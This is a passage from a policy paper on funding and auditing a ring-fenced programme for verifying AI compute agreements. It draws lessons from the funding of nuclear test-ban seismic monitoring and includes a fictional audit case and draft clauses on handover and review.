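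The Arlington centre stayed open until March 2000, and the United States then donated the software and documentation to the Commission in Vienna. At $30 million a year, three years of overlap would have cost $90 million, while the Commission's whole budget for 1996 and 1997 was $27.5 million. By 2002 the Commission's annual budget had grown to about $85 million, with the cost shared among all the states that had signed the treaty. Some staff also moved, including NORSAR's chief seismic analyst, who worked at the Arlington centre for eight months in 1995 and later spent seven years as a lead analyst in Vienna.

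The handover succeeded partly because the Commission had permanent funding. However, Ringdal and colleagues report that experts had expected to complete most of the monitoring network in three or four years, but it was about 90% complete after 25 years. Research on event locations also continued, with five annual workshops in Oslo.

The treaty has still not entered into force, but according to CTBTO (2025), the Commission has 187 member states and provisionally runs the monitoring system and data centre. It also has a centre in Austria for testing equipment and training staff. It held large practice inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and announced in 2025 that it planned a third in Namibia for October and November 2026. Governments could likewise set up a small preparatory body for AI compute before an agreement takes effect, so that researchers have an organisation to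 hand their work to.

A trial system can cause a real dispute. In August 1997 the third test's network detected a small seismic event near Russia's former Arctic test site, and US officials suspected a nuclear explosion. NORSAR told ARPA that the event was about 100 kilometres east of the test site's island. That November an independent American panel concluded that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but couldn't say for certain whether it was an earthquake or another kind of explosion. Before a field trial in a data centre, the partners should therefore agree on how to investigate an alarm and who may announce it.

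### What happened to Project Vela's seismographs

The worldwide seismograph network built under Project Vela had many users, but none was obliged to pay for it. A panel of scientists described the network's finances in the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. By 1967 Vela had contributed about $9 million, other American institutions more than $2.7 million, and foreign ones perhaps more than $6.5 million. Running the network cost less than $1 million a year, including an annual maintenance and calibration visit to each station.

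Vela then began to withdraw its money, and the civilian agency responsible for the stations didn't receive enough to replace it. The network nearly failed, but the National Science Foundation rescued it with $283,500 a year. The agency found a similar amount for 31 American stations, and some local institutions paid for their own. Together, the foundation's and the agency's contributions were probably not much more than half of the old operating budget, before adjusting for inflation.

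The US Geological Survey (USGS) took over the stations in the early 1970s. It asked for a dedicated budget for fiscal 1976, but its parent department deleted the request. The next year the department supported the request, but the White House budget office deleted it. By then, three quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit, and the quality of the records was falling. The panel asked for at least $860,000 a year, less than 5% of what the network's builders had contributed by 1967.

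The National Academies' *Support for the Improved Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* reported that at least 14 federal agencies depended on seismological information. The panel wanted a group of these agencies to oversee the network, with a stable budget and a review every five years. Such a group could represent users well, but each agency might expect another to pay. One agency should therefore be responsible for the funding, even if others advise it.

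The network survived. The USGS later provided the stations with instruments, training, supplies and maintenance (USGS, *Design concepts for a Global Telemetered Seismograph Network*). By 1997, it and a consortium of more than 90 universities were upgrading them (USGS, *Taking the Earth's Pulse*, 1997). The National Science Foundation and the USGS now run the successor network, which still provides data for detecting nuclear explosions (EarthScope, *Upcoming changes in the operation of the NSF-funded Global Seismographic Network stations*). It is unclear when the USGS first got a stable budget for this work. Scientists' interest in earthquakes kept the stations open, but there wasn't enough money to maintain them properly in the first decade.

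Norway had more warning when ARPA stopped paying for three of its seismic arrays in the 1990s. Congress had decided that the technology was mature enough for other agencies to take over. In March 1995 ARPA proposed transferring the arrays and their costs to Norway over two years. NORSAR asked the Norwegian foreign ministry for 10 million kroner a year, but the ministry refused. NORSAR then won a contract under a programme on nuclear safety in the far north, which paid 2.1 million kroner in 1995 and 8.2 million by 1998. Two years' notice gave NORSAR time to find this money, but it would have been safer for ARPA to secure a new sponsor before announcing its departure.

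### What an auditor should measure

An auditor needs to check whether the programme kept its money, staff and findings separate from operational work. The table lists one proposed measure for each main risk. The warning levels are judgements, and a programme could have a good reason for crossing one.

| What to check | Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on purpose | Spending that fits the Fund's legal purpose, as a share of all spending | Below 95% |
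| Staff lent to operations | Days of operational work, as a share of all researchers' working days | Above 10%, or any day that the borrower has not paid for |
| Publication delays | Number of papers in security review for more than 30 days, and the longest wait | Any wait above 210 days |
| Unwelcome results | Share of failed tests that the Fund has announced, compared with the share of passed ones | Failures announced less often or later |
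| Replication | Main findings that another team has repeated on its own hardware, as a share of all main findings | Below one third after two years |
| Dependence on one hardware donor | Computing time from the largest donor, as a share of the total used in published experiments | Above 25% |

The 10% limit on staff loans is two researchers out of twenty, the most that clause 7 allows on loan at once. The 210 days come from clauses 13 and 14, which allow a 30-day review followed by two objections of 90 days each.

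Managers could manipulate most of these figures. They might count a paper as published when the journal has printed only a summary, or leave a failed test out of the records. The auditor should therefore require researchers to register each test before it starts, and compare their time sheets with the testbed's log of who used it. A target for the number of failed tests would be a mistake, because researchers could meet it by testing devices they knew to be bad.

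### An audit in the third year

Suppose the National Audit Office examines the £40 million programme at the end of its third year. All figures here are fictional and in first-year prices, with each budget item spread evenly over the four years.

The programme looks healthy in its annual report. It received £10 million and spent £9.8 million, all under the approved headings. It employed 20 researchers, as planned. Security reviews took an average of 20 days. Seven of the eight device tests it announced were passes, and other teams had replicated six of its ten main findings. A chip maker had provided some free computing.

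The auditors start with the time records. The 20 researchers worked 220 days each, or 4,400 days in total. Five of them spent the whole year testing AI models for the government, which took 1,100 days, or 25% of the total. Their salaries and overheads cost £1 million, and the operational programme paid none of it. According to the testbed's log, the same model tests used 40% of its time. The auditors also find from invoices that £400,000 of the money for joint experiments paid for an AI summit, and that the host's administration bill included £300,000 for services used by other teams.

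| Item | Reported spending (£ million) | Spent on something else (£ million) | Spent on purpose (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Testbed | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Red team | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Joint experiments | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Administration | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Total | 9.80 | 2.70 | 7.10 |

Only 72% of the spending went on verification research, although the accounts contain no false entries. The other £2.7 million is nearly three times the £1 million a minister may borrow in an emergency under clause 6, and no minister had told Parliament about a loan.

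The crowded testbed caused other problems. Researchers who couldn't get time on it used the chip maker's free computing, which supplied 70% of the computing time in their published experiments. They also postponed an attack on that company's security features. Four of the six replications used the original team's equipment, so only two of the ten main findings had been repeated on separate hardware.

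The average review time of 20 days covered only the 14 papers whose reviews had finished. Four more papers had been waiting for 150, 240, 260 and 310 days, and the last three were past the limit. Each of the four described a device that had failed its test. The Fund had not announced those failures, although clause 15 required it to do so within 30 days, whatever happened to the papers.

Researchers had therefore completed 12 tests, with seven passes and five failures. The true pass rate was 58%, compared with 88% in the announced results. If officials had chosen eight of the 12 results at random, the chance of including all seven passes would have been about 1%. This doesn't prove that anyone held back the failures deliberately, because papers about weaknesses need more careful review, but it gives the auditors a strong reason to read the correspondence between the reviewers and the ministry.

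The delayed results are the most serious finding, because if ministers go into negotiations believing that nearly every device works, they may agree to rely on one that doesn't. The government can repay the £2.7 million, although the five lost person-years will be harder to replace. The auditors should ask for the pass or fail results to be published immediately and for the researchers to return to their own work.

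The model tests may still have been urgent enough to justify moving five engineers, but the minister should have made that decision openly.

### When to end, renew or merge the ring fence

The government should decide what happens next by the end of the third year. If it waits until the money is about to run out, the best engineers will already be looking for other jobs.

The government should renew the ring fence if important problems remain unsolved and researchers have a plausible way to make progress. The lack of a treaty isn't a good reason to stop, since Project Vela began four years before the 1963 treaty. One failed device isn't a good reason either. But if several independent red teams have defeated every serious approach and outside reviewers see no promising alternative, the government should close the programme and publish what it learned.

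A method can move into an operational budget once it has passed its field trial and a user has money to run it for several years. Only the costs of installation, maintenance and training should move. Research on the method's weaknesses should keep its separate funding.

Operational budgets aren't always safe either. In 2025 the US weather and ocean agency NOAA told the operators of nine Alaskan seismic stations used for tsunami warnings that it couldn't fund another year, according to KUOW's *Tsunami alert stations to go dark in January*. The stations had relied on a long-standing annual contract. The University of Alaska kept them running temporarily. Before the Fund gives up a monitor, it should ask for a budget commitment of more than a year.

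These clauses continue the earlier ones.

32. **Future user.** Before a field trial starts, a minister names the body that would use the device and pay to run it. If there is none, the minister says so publicly, and the Fund may keep the device ready for up to five years.

33. **Gradual handover.** As an exception to clause 1, the Fund may pay two thirds of a device's running costs in its first year of use and one third in its second. The user pays the rest, and all the costs after that.

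34. **Attacks after adoption.** The red team may test a device for as long as anyone relies on it. The user may not control the red team's budget.

35. **Audit.** The National Audit Office publishes the six measures in the checklist every year, together with the records needed to recalculate them, except for listed secrets.

36. **Review.** Independent reviewers start work 18 months before the last payment and report within six months. Parliament then votes on whether to renew the Fund, close it or move part of its work to a user. If Parliament doesn't vote in time, the Fund receives one more year's money.
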